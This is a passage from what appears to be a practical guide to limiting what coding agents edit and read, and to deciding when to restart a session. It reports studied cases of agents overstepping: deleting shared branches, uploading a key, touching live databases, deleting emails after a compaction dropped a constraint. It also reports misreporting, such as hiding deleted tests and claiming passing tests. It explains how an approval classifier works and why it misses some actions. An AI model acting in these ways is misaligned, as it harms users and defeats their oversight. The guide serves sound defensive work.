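An agent can also stay in the right file but rewrite far more of it than the task needs. The rewritten code may pass every test, but the developer has to read it all to find the change she wanted.

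Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured this with 400 short Python functions. They introduced one or two small bugs into each working function and asked a model to fix it. Because they had made the bugs themselves, they knew the smallest repair was to reverse them.

Their measure compares the model's repair with that smallest repair. Let $C$ be the function with the bug, $G$ the known repair and $M$ the model's version. The distance $d$ between two versions is the number of tokens (here, words and symbols of code) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess is

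$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Suppose a 40-token function that checks whether a reset link is still valid has `>` where it should have `<`. The known repair replaces one token, so $d(G,C) = 1/40 = 0.025$. The model corrects the sign but also adds 20 tokens to handle missing dates. That makes 21 changes in a function that now has 60 tokens, so $d(M,C) = 21/60 = 0.35$ and the excess is 0.325. When three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs and picked the one that was easier to review, the measure matched the majority's choice in about 95% of the cases they could decide.

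The standard request ended with "Fix and complete my function." In a second round, the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Averaged over 50 combinations of model and settings, the excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of functions that the model repaired at the first attempt rose by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell in all 50 combinations, and the share repaired rose in 40. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting had one of the largest excesses in the first round, and it fell by nearly half, from 0.299 to 0.159.

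The small gain in correctness is reassuring, because a limit on changes could have made the models less able to fix the bugs. A plausible reason for the gain is that a model that rewrites working code has more chances to break it. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the right repair was to change `break` to `continue`. A small model also rewrote the surrounding logic, and its version failed the tests.

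The instruction reduced the excess by only about a third. In one extreme case without such an instruction, GPT-5.4 repaired a one-line mistake by deleting 5 lines and adding 60, most of which checked for problems that no test covered. Zhu and colleagues found that such extra checks were the most common kind of over-editing, appearing in 64% of the most heavily rewritten repairs.

The functions averaged about ten lines, and the models worked without tools, so these numbers don't carry over directly to an agent in a repository of 400 files. Agents do over-edit, though. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that the worst agent on each measure made unintended changes inside functions in 59% of runs on coding tasks, created unrequested files in 10% of them, and modified unrelated files in 21.5% of runs on file management tasks. Typical rates may be much lower.

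### How to write the limit

A useful limit says which files or systems the agent may change, which actions it may not take, what to do about other problems it finds, and when to stop. For the password task, the developer could add this to her request:

> You may change `auth/tokens.py` and `tests/test_tokens.py`, and run the tests and a local copy of the shop. Don't change other files, install packages, push code or connect to the live database. Keep as much of the existing code as possible. If you notice another problem, describe it in your final message but don't fix it. If reset links can't last an hour without a change to another file, stop and tell me which file and why. You're done when a new link still works after ten minutes and the tests in `tests/test_tokens.py` pass.

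The list of files would have ruled out all three edits she had to reverse. It also rules out the reorganisation of `auth/session.py`. If she knew only that the code was somewhere in `auth`, she could name the folder, but that would put `auth/session.py` back in scope.

The list of actions covers harm that doesn't involve the project's files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions incidents from the company's log in which agents deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server, uploaded an engineer's access key to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database. A rule about which files to edit would have prevented none of these. The list should leave out actions the agent needs for its checks, so the developer lets it run a local copy of the shop.

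The agent will often find other problems, and it also needs to know what to do with them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an example in which the user asked the agent to fix the code that reads dates and change nothing outside it. The agent fixed the bug, then reformatted the file and renamed three functions. It also deleted two failing tests elsewhere and changed the project's automated checks. Its closing message mentioned the tidying but not the deleted tests. Those tests had been failing before the session began, so the user might well have wanted to hear about them. Telling the agent to report other problems gives it an acceptable way to handle them.

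The stopping condition has to be consistent with the other instructions. If the developer had written "You're done when all tests pass" and an unrelated stock test was already failing, the agent would have to break either that instruction or the one not to fix other problems.

A conflict of this kind sharply lowered one agent's score in an experiment by Dhuri (2026). *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes how four coding agents were given a one-page file of rules. One rule told them to do exactly what the task asked. Another told them to add idempotency keys, which prevent a program from processing the same request twice, although the tasks didn't call for them. Three agents followed the task and scored within 2.5 points of their results without the file. Codex followed the rule about keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It often reported that it had finished and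 that all tests passed, which was true of the tests it had written itself. The failures came from only four small projects, so they don't show how often Codex would make this choice elsewhere.

Dhuri's rules were in a file such as `AGENTS.md`, which many agents read at the start of every session. Such a file suits limits that apply to every task, but people forget to update it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex worked on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those 20 the project's original tests then failed. After the researchers added one sentence to make the agents follow the existing code, no agent rewrote it. A limit that concerns a single task is better in the request itself, so that it doesn't stay in the file and mislead the agent in later tasks.

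### When the limit blocks the right fix

The developer can only write a good limit if she knows roughly where the change belongs. Suppose she had assumed at the start that the lifetime of a reset link was a setting and had written, "Change only files in `config/`." The right constant is in `auth/tokens.py`, so the agent couldn't have fixed the links without breaking the limit. The only 300-second timeout in `config/` belongs to the cache, so her limit would have pushed the agent towards the same mistake it made without one.

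Even a limit based on the right diagnosis can be too tight. If she had allowed changes only to `auth/tokens.py`, the agent could have corrected the constant but not the outdated test. The correct fix would then have made the test suite fail, and the agent might have changed the constant back to 300 to make the suite pass.

*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) considers three ways to deal with a limit that turns out to be wrong. The agent can be required to obey it anyway, it can ask a person or another agent to extend it, or it can extend the limit itself and record why. The developer's message uses the second approach, so she has a short wait if the agent needs another file. Letting the agent extend its own limit is faster, and it may be acceptable for source code under version control, where she can read the reason afterwards and reverse the edit. It would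 be reckless for a live database, where it's better for the task to fail than for the agent to give itself access.

If she doesn't know where the change belongs, she should wait to list the files. She can first ask the agent to investigate in plan mode, then take the list from the plan she approves.

### Limits that don't rely on the model

Dhuri's experiment also tested an enforced limit, which controls what an agent can do, rather than only telling it what the user wants. The agents worked with a simulated online service, and in 90 runs a filter blocked forbidden requests to it. Agents attempted such requests in 5 of those runs, and the filter stopped every one. Without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Of the five runs with blocked requests, three involved agents without the rules file and two involved agents with it, which is far too few to tell whether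 the rules made a difference.

The simplest way to limit what a coding agent may change is a permission rule in the harness, which can allow or refuse certain kinds of tool call. A rule that refused edits in `shop/` would have protected the stock code even if the agent had been sure the code needed changing. But as with plan mode, the agent could still change files through the shell, which a rule for the editing tool doesn't cover.

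A sandbox closes that gap by restricting what any command can reach. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, Claude Code can run shell commands with restrictions on files and the network, and can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. The developer could therefore start it in `auth/` to keep it from changing the cache, the stock code and the emails. But it couldn't change `tests/` either, so this limit is also slightly too tight for the task. If the developer had started it in the main project folder, as is usual, the sandbox would have allowed all the unwanted edits.

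Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic says that each new ability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. A user who keeps running into these problems may switch the sandbox off.

The table compares these limits on the edit that started the trouble in the shop.

| Limit | What enforces it | Would it have stopped the edit to `config/cache.py`? |
|---|---|---|
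| A list of allowed files in the request | Only the model's compliance | Probably |
| A permission rule | The harness | Yes, if it covered `config/`, unless the agent used a shell command |
| A sandbox | Restrictions on files and the network | Only if `config/` was outside the folders it could write to |
| Approval of each edit | The user | Only if she noticed the mistake |
| Auto mode | A second model | No, because edits inside the project skip the review |

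### Approval fatigue and auto mode

People who have to approve every action get used to approving without reading, because most requests are harmless. This habit, called approval fatigue, is already in place by the time a harmful request comes along. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. But most of the paid testers in the company's experiment, described earlier, missed a dangerous command, so inattention probably explains a large part of the high acceptance rate.

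Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, is meant to reduce the number of requests. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code it is the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Each action goes through up to three levels:

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching, along with actions that the user's own settings permit.
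2. It also allows edits to files inside the project, on the grounds that the user can review them through version control.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier first runs a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at more length before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action.

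The classifier treats anything the agent chooses to do by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it doesn't count a question such as "can we fix this?" as an instruction. It reads the user's messages, so it also sees the limit the developer gave the agent. If she has written "don't connect to the live database" and the agent tries to do so from the shell, the classifier can check the command against what she wrote.

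Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases of overreach from their sessions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the overreach cases. After a mistaken block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it has to stop and ask the user.

The 17% is much less certain because it is based on about nine missed actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Vague permission is therefore risky even when a second model checks the agent's actions, so the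 developer should name any destructive action she wants.

Anthropic considers auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, a large improvement for people who had switched off permission requests altogether, but possibly a step back for those who read each request carefully. It advises against using auto mode in place of human review on important infrastructure.

Auto mode would not have helped the shop. The classifier would never have seen the agent's edits, because they were all inside the project, and the test runs it did see were harmless. The classifier still skipped edits inside the project in version 2.1.288, according to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approving agents' actions. Someone who starts Claude Code with its default settings and relies on auto mode to keep the agent on task has no protection against the most common kind of unwanted change, an ordinary edit to the wrong file.

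For the password task, writing down the limit and checking the list of changed files are probably enough, because she can undo any stray edit in seconds. If the agent also had the login for the shop's live database, she should take that login away before the agent starts, even if she has clearly told it not to connect.

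## Limiting what the agent reads

Limits on editing would have protected the shop's stock code, but the agent could still have spent much of its run reading about caching. By call 30 it had opened 21 files, though the fix needs only two. Few users think to limit reading, since it changes nothing on disk.

### Why reading has a cost

The harness sends the whole context to the model at every step, so the user pays for the same file many times, though usually at a lower price after the first time.

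The added text also draws the agent's attention away from the user's instructions. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) describes an agent told to record results in an existing file without changing the column names. With a lot of other material in its context, the agent made up its own names without ever looking at the file.

The files an agent reads can also give it more work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested the instruction files that many projects keep for agents. The files didn't significantly improve the results, but they made runs more expensive, mostly because agents followed the instructions.

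Some files are risky even to read. If the agent opens a file of passwords, the harness sends the passwords to the company that runs the model, and they may also end up in the saved session. A web page or downloaded file can contain hostile instructions, which reach the model in the same context as the user's request.

### How much extra text hurts

Zeng and colleagues gave agents 15 kinds of office task, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same but varied how much text the agent would have to read, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model made 75 attempts at each length.

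| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

These drops overstate the harm from irrelevant text, because the longer versions include more courses and so more exams to enter. The longest also exceeded the context windows of Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the harness had to cut earlier material. All the models date from 2025.

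*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of length better by padding short problems with unrelated essays. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word, but its accuracy had dropped by 24.2%. Padding with blank space also lowered accuracy, though less consistently. On school maths problems, GPT-4o lost 7 points with 30,000 blank tokens, while a Gemini model gained 6. These models are older still, and none was working as an agent. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the context of agents, including one that ran on GPT-4.1 nano. Most got worse as the padding grew, and some got sharply worse beyond 100,000 tokens.

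Newer models may cope better with long contexts. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 accumulate between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens before the harness shortened the context, and scores barely changed across that range. If long contexts hurt these models badly, the lower limit should have raised their scores, unless shortening the context did as much harm as it prevented.

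Removing text can also make an agent perform worse. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had nine models, most of them small or old, carry out chains of simple operations, such as updating account balances. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the model saw its full history and by 50% when it saw a shortened one. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) reports a similar problem with a current model, Claude Opus 5, operating medical imaging software from screenshots. Its unsolved runs lasted 23 steps when it could see the last ten screenshots and 62 when it could see only the latest, because it kept repeating actions it could no longer see.

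So a user should try to keep irrelevant files out of the context but leave the agent its record of what it has done.

### What compaction drops

Heavy reading can make an agent lose a user's instruction entirely during compaction, the automatic summarising of a nearly full context. According to Salle and colleagues, most harnesses start compaction when the context window is 90% to 95% full and have the model write the summary.

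Compaction lets an agent keep working when it would otherwise have to stop. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of formal mathematics, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 96 problems within its first context window and another 83 after compaction. The strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, finished all their successful runs within the first window.

To see what summaries leave out, Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat and had a language model list the 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them. It dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the limits on what to touch and 35.9% of the instructions on how to work. The individual percentages are rough because the 269 constraints are split across seven categories, but the gap is large. The researchers suspect that the model keeps what is needed to continue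 the task, which doesn't include limits. An agent can also recover a lost requirement from the code it has already written, but a limit such as "don't touch the stock code" may exist only in the conversation.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In another of their tests, the task came with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the harness's instructions were to keep constraints. Across all summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

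In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, when a scripted user told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. In *Governance Decay* (2026), agents broke a rule in 38% of cases when the summary had dropped it, and never when the summary had kept it.

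Stating a limit in strong terms helps only a little. With one summarising prompt, adding "This is an important constraint:" raised the share of rules that gpt-oss-120b kept from 9% to 22%. Wang and colleagues got above 90% by having a second model keep a separate list of the user's constraints and attach it to each summary.

A user can do a rough version of this by hand. In Claude Code, `/compact` accepts instructions, so the developer could write, "/compact Keep this rule word for word: change only `auth/tokens.py` and `tests/test_tokens.py`." Anthropic also suggests putting standing instructions for compaction in the project's `CLAUDE.md` file. Repeating the important limits after any compaction is worthwhile, though limits that the harness enforces don't depend on the summary.

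### How to keep the reading narrow

At the start of the password task, the developer could have written:

> Which line sets how long a password-reset link lasts? I think it's in `auth/`, but check. Search for "reset" before you open any files. After five files, stop and tell me which ones you read and quote the line. Don't edit anything yet.

The message contains a question with a definite answer. "Investigate how the shop handles timeouts" would give the agent no clear point at which to stop, and every file about caching would count as relevant.

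It also gives the agent a starting place. If she knew the file, she could name it. In Claude Code, typing `@auth/tokens.py` makes the agent read that file before it responds. But a wrong starting place can mislead the agent. *I Put One Example in a Prompt*, on wshoffner.dev, describes giving an agent web access to a project, with the address of the source folder as an example. Over ten runs, the agent made 70 requests for folders and code files and never opened the documentation. With ordinary file tools and no example, it looked for the documentation first. That's why the message includes "I think" and "but check".

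The search term should come from what the user complained about. The shop's agent searched before it read, but it searched for "timeout", a guess about the mechanism. A search for "reset" would have found `RESET_LINK_TTL`. Ordinary text search is usually enough. *ContextBench* (2026) compared five agents running on GPT-5, and the one with only basic shell commands best balanced finding the files a task needed against avoiding others. However, it solved 47.2% of the tasks, while the best of the five solved 51.2%. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) found that a search tool that accepts plain-language questions returned more of the relevant files but also more irrelevant ones.

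Five files is a reasonable stopping point for a small fix. The 1,136 tasks in ContextBench needed about four files each, even though the researchers chose them partly because the changes were scattered. Limiting the number of lines per read makes less sense. Devstral 2 read about 12 lines at a time and needed 22 rounds, at $0.91 per task, while GPT-5 read 119 lines at a time and needed 6 rounds, at $0.45. The two models have different prices, but extra rounds also add to the cost because each one sends the context again.

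If the question is broad, the main agent can give it to a subagent, which reads the files in its own context window and returns a summary. This keeps the files out of the main context, but the tokens used to read them still cost money. Delegation can also go wrong. In Zeng and colleagues' tests at 128,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 34.0% of the time in a simple loop and 26.7% in Anthropic's own agent framework, which offers subagents. In some runs, it started many subagents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself.

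The developer should make sure the subagent gets a specific question and tools for reading and searching, but not for editing. She should also ask for a list of the files it opened and the lines that support its answer. According to Bui, OpenDev's harness doesn't save a subagent's messages, so the subagent's report may be the only record of what it read.

### Blocking private files

Asking an agent not to open a file often works. The developer at wshoffner.dev told an agent to stay out of a private file, and the agent reported that it had done so. But this is one case, and the agent's own report is the only evidence. Compaction may also remove such a request from the agent's context.

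For passwords and customer data, a harness rule that blocks the agent from reading the files is safer. As with edits, the rule needs a sandbox behind it, or the agent may still print the file with a shell command. Keeping the file somewhere the agent's account can't reach also works. The block has to be in place before the session starts. If the agent has already read a password, the developer should replace it, since deleting the conversation doesn't take back what the harness has sent.

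### Twenty-one files or two

Suppose each of the shop's files is 2,000 tokens long (200 lines of 10 tokens each) and a search returns 300 tokens. Reading all 21 files adds 42,000 tokens to the context. Running one search and reading two files adds 4,300, about a tenth as much.

The difference is larger once the repeated sending is included. If a run has $n$ tool calls and call $i$ returns $s_i$ tokens, every later request contains that result, including the request for the closing message. The total is

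$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(n+1-i)$$

| | The agent's actual run | One search and two files |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 30 | 6 |
| Tokens read | 42,000 | 4,300 |
| Tokens sent, counting repeats | 698,000 | 19,800 |

The first column counts only the files and assumes the run reaches its closing message. The second assumes a search, two reads, two edits and a test run. The long run sends about 35 times as many tokens as the short one. Because repeated text is usually cheaper, the long run would cost between 10 and 35 times as much.

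The 42,000 tokens would fill about a fifth of a 200,000-token window, so compaction wouldn't start, and the length alone might not make a current model perform much worse. The files' subject matter probably did more harm, since most were about caching or stock.

### When the agent should read more

Acting on too little information was a common cause of wrong diagnoses in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. In ContextBench, GPT-5 missed about a third of the files that experts considered necessary, and the models that found more of the necessary code also solved more tasks. With only four models, that may just mean that better models are better at both. Zeng and colleagues describe a clear case in which an agent fetched the first 100 products from a shop with over 200, found no match, and concluded that the shop had none.

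This is a good reason to have the agent report back when it reaches the limit. "Report after five files" lets the developer decide whether the evidence is good enough, whereas "Fix it after five files" would push the agent to act on whatever it had found. She can't judge the evidence by the number of files, as the shop agent's first twelve showed. She should ask whether the agent can quote a line and show how it produces the behaviour she complained about. If it can't, it needs to read more, and what is missing from its explanation usually suggests where to look.

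| What the developer sees | Where the agent should look next |
|---|---|
| The search finds nothing useful | Other words for the same thing, such as "expire" or "token" |
| Several lines could be responsible | The code that uses each of them |
| The line gets its value from another file | That file |
| The change is in place, but links still expire after five minutes | Anything else that checks or limits a link's lifetime |

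Each step widens the search by a file or two, so there's no need to open a whole folder. If the agent reads another five files without finding the answer, the question or the search term is probably wrong. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that each model usually has a point beyond which opening more files is a sign that it's struggling. The developer could then tell the agent what she knows about how the links work, or ask a colleague where the code is.

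## Undoing the work and starting again

Suppose the shop's developer has told the agent twice that the cache has nothing to do with reset links, and the agent has just opened another file about caching. She can write a third correction or discard some of the work and start again. Restarting loses whatever the agent has learned about the shop, so it is worth doing only if the old conversation now does more harm than good.

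### How failed attempts affect later ones

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured this harm by giving 11 models problems, each with a wrong solution that the models had to check before writing their own. Performance typically dropped by 10% to 20%, but the drop varied widely. On one set of competition maths problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 59% to 21%, GPT-5 from 91% to 85%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%.

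Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't solve the problem. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions still resembled the wrong draft more than solutions written from scratch did. Similarly, the shop's agent might accept that the cache is the wrong target and then look for another timeout in `config/`. These models had no tools, though, and an agent may find evidence that leads it away from its first approach.

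Something similar happens in ordinary chats. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write replies within 150 real conversations, and a second model flagged 14.3% of the replies for wrongly carrying over something from an earlier one. In the flagged replies, the model most often stuck to its earlier approach after the user had corrected it or added details. When the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, the flagged problems they retested disappeared, but this was almost inevitable because the model could no longer see the old replies.

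### The same task, whole or in pieces

The best-known evidence for starting again comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split 600 instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing a function or a database query, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. For comparison, the models also received each full instruction in one message, either as originally written or as a list of the pieces.

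Across 15 models, the list's score was 95.1% of the original instruction's. Spreading the pieces over several messages lowered the score by 39%. The models' best runs got only a little worse, but their results became much less reliable: good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The models often answered too early, filled the gaps with guesses and then built on those guesses, much as the shop's agent did.

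With two of the models and four of the tasks, the researchers also tested whether restating everything would help.

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message, in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time, then all of them restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece at a time, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
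| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |

Restating everything at the end of the old conversation recovered about half of the loss, while giving the same information in a new conversation recovered over 90%. The old conversation was evidently still interfering even when the model had a complete request.

These models are old and had no tools, and the simulated user only added information and never told a model it was wrong. The loss also depends on the task. Scores didn't fall in a translation test, where the models could handle each new group of sentences separately.

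In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the main comparison with five models, some of them newer. Scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. They then replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 50.9% of the failures into successes and 14.7% of the successes into failures. Some of these changes will have been due to chance, because the models' answers varied between identical runs.

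Erasing the replies improved average performance across all tasks by only 2.7 points and lowered it on code by 13.3 points, perhaps because the replies contained code worth keeping. But a user who already knows that the work has failed doesn't risk losing a successful result, so the first percentage matters more to her than the average.

Coding agents also do worse when requirements arrive gradually. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the best models solved roughly 50% of tasks when given the full request and 25% to 27% when a simulated user revealed the requirements over time. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), the pass rate fell from 46.7% in the first round of requests to 7.7% in the tenth. The paper attributes much of this drop to what had accumulated in the agents' working folders, which a new conversation alone wouldn't clear.

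*UserSWE* (2026) is more encouraging about long conversations. Four leading agents had solved between 76.4% and 81.9% of its tasks by the eighth turn. GPT-6 Astra was last of the four through the third turn but first by the eighth, so stopping early would have made it look weaker than it was. These figures don't show whether a new session would have solved the tasks sooner.

Laban and colleagues attribute the drop to unreliable models, while Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough but misjudge what the user means. Under either explanation, a single complete request should help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training closed much of the gap in small models, so restarts may eventually become less necessary.

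### When to stop correcting

Anthropic's documents give three different rules of thumb. Its best-practice guide tells users to correct Claude as soon as they notice a problem, but to clear the conversation and write a better request after two failed corrections. The guide claims that a clean session with a better prompt "almost always" beats a long one full of corrections, though it gives no data for this. The experiments above support the general idea but not the specific limit of two corrections. The tips from Anthropic's engineers, mentioned earlier, recommend going back to plan mode as soon as something goes wrong.

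A second failed correction might matter because each failure makes it more likely that the agent is stuck. Suppose that for 80% of mistakes, each correction has a 70% chance of working, while for the other 20% the agent is stuck and each correction has only a 10% chance. The first correction then has a 58% chance of working. If it fails, the second has a 44% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 28% chance.

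Let $t_c$ be the time a correction takes, $t_r$ the time for a restart and $p_r$ the chance that a restart works. If the user would repeat the restart until it worked, it takes $t_r/p_r$ on average, and another correction is worth trying only if its chance of success $p_c$ satisfies

$$p_c > \frac{t_c\,p_r}{t_r}$$

Suppose a correction takes 4 minutes, a restart takes 10, and a restart has an 80% chance of working. The threshold is then 32%, so she should restart after the second failure. If a restart took 30 minutes because the agent had to reread a large project, the threshold would fall to about 11% and more corrections would be worthwhile.

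Only failed corrections of the same problem should count toward the decision to start again. Ten successful corrections to different details of a large feature are no reason to do so.

| Situation | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| The approach is right and one detail is wrong | Correct it straight away |
| The approach is wrong, or the user doesn't know where the change belongs | Stop and ask for a plan |
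| The same mistake has survived two clear corrections | Restart with a better request |
| The user has changed the requirements many times | Restart with the final version |

Restarting too readily also wastes good work. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated how different restart rules affect agents with a limited number of steps. Restarting failed runs at the best point would have raised success from 44% to 57%, but that assumes knowing which runs would fail. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered success by 7 points, and so did restarting wherever GPT-6 Astra judged a run had gone wrong. Both rules abandoned runs that would have succeeded.

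Waiting for the agent to give up isn't a good alternative. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents in the terminal, found that the agent kept running without real progress in 82% of failed attempts to recover from a decisive error. The paper advises rechecking the diagnosis if a repair takes much longer than such repairs usually do.

### From "undo that" to a new session

The user can often recover without a full restart. The table lists the options from least to most drastic, and most of the details come from Claude Code.

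| Move | What happens to the files | What happens to the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to revert its changes | The agent changes them back, perhaps imperfectly | It stays, including the failed attempt |
| Restore only the files | They return to the checkpoint | It stays |
| Restore only the conversation | They stay as they are | It returns to the checkpoint |
| Restore both | They return to the checkpoint | It returns to the checkpoint |
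| Summarise and continue | They stay as they are | A summary replaces part of it |
| Open a new session | They stay unless the user restores them | The new session starts without it |

Asking the agent to revert suits a small, recent edit. The agent can also reverse things that a checkpoint doesn't cover, for example by uninstalling a package. But it may miss one of its edits or remove something else, so the user should check the changed files afterwards. Some developers prefer to undo the work themselves. In Tang and colleagues' data, developers took over in 13.33% of the overreach episodes with a known ending, a higher share than for any other kind of problem. The researchers think clicking an undo button is easier than describing a rollback.

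A checkpoint is more exact. Claude Code creates one for every message the user sends and saves a copy of each file before the agent's editing tools change it. If the user restores only the files, the agent's context keeps the useful material it has read, but also the edits that were undone, so she should tell it what she restored. Restoring only the conversation makes sense when the edits are good but the discussion has gone wrong.

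In the shop, the agent made all 30 calls in one turn, so the only checkpoint is before the first call. Restoring it would also undo the email edit, which the developer wants to keep. If she saved her own work in version control before she started, she can restore `config/cache.py`, `tests/test_cache.py` and `shop/stock.py` individually.

Summarising keeps more of the session. In Claude Code, the user can pick a message and summarise either everything after it or everything before it. Summarising what came after the first wrong turn shortens the record of the failed attempts and leaves the earlier conversation intact. In the chats that Huang and colleagues studied, one-sentence summaries of old replies often worked better than the full replies, while deleting everything made the answers much worse.

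But a summary can preserve the mistake. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports that wordy summaries of failed coding runs kept the restarted agent following its old reasoning. The user should also restate the limits she set, as after any compaction.

A new session removes the conversation but leaves the agent's edits on disk. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), three agents retried tasks they had solved from a clean start, this time starting from the leftovers of earlier work. They failed between 61.9% and 81.3% of the time. These rates somewhat overstate the harm, because the agents would probably have failed some of the tasks on a second clean attempt too. They are still a good reason to restore the files before starting again.

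The old edits may still contain something useful. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, a new agent without the old conversation did better when it could inspect the earlier edits and keep or discard them than when it started from nothing. A user can do something similar by saving the old edits on a separate branch before restoring the files, then telling the new agent about the branch only if it has something worth reusing.

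### What no checkpoint restores

Claude Code's checkpoints don't record changes made by shell commands or other programs. If the agent had used a shell command to replace 300 with 3600 in several files, restoring a checkpoint could leave some of those changes in place. The list of changed files in version control would show them if those files are tracked.

Other changes are outside the project's files. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that an agent may install packages, fill databases, change settings or start services. The paper's solution is to save the state of the whole machine, which is practical if the agent works in a sandbox. Restoring that state still can't take back an email or undo a deployment to another server. The user has to deal with these separately, by sending a correction, putting the previous version back online or restoring the database from a backup.

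So before clearing the conversation, the developer should ask the agent which of its commands changed anything outside the project, and compare its answer with the log. She should also stop any background tasks before restoring the files.

### Writing the new request

A restart with the original request could produce the same search for "timeout" and the same wrong guess. The new request should include what the developer has learned since then. She has restored the three files, kept the edit to the email and found out where the constant is, so she can write:

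> Make password-reset links last one hour instead of five minutes. `RESET_LINK_TTL` in `auth/tokens.py` sets their lifetime in seconds. Change it from 300 to 3600. The reset-link test in `tests/test_tokens.py` checks for 300, so run it after the change, confirm that it fails, then update the expected value. Change only those two files; the text in `emails/reset.html` already gives the lifetime as one hour. Finally, check that a new link still works after ten minutes. If it doesn't, stop and tell me what you found.

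The developer leaves the cache out of the request. The agent no longer needs to know about the wrong theory, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that describing a failed attempt can make a model more likely to return to it. If the developer still didn't know where the constant was, one sentence ruling out the cache would be worth that risk, because it would save the agent from repeating the search.

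Users can find it hard to remember every requirement after a long conversation. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then taking the answer to a new conversation. The user should edit the answer before reusing it, because it may include things the user never requested. The shop's agent, for example, might well list "raise the cache timeout" as a requirement, although the developer never asked for it.

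### When the same trouble comes back

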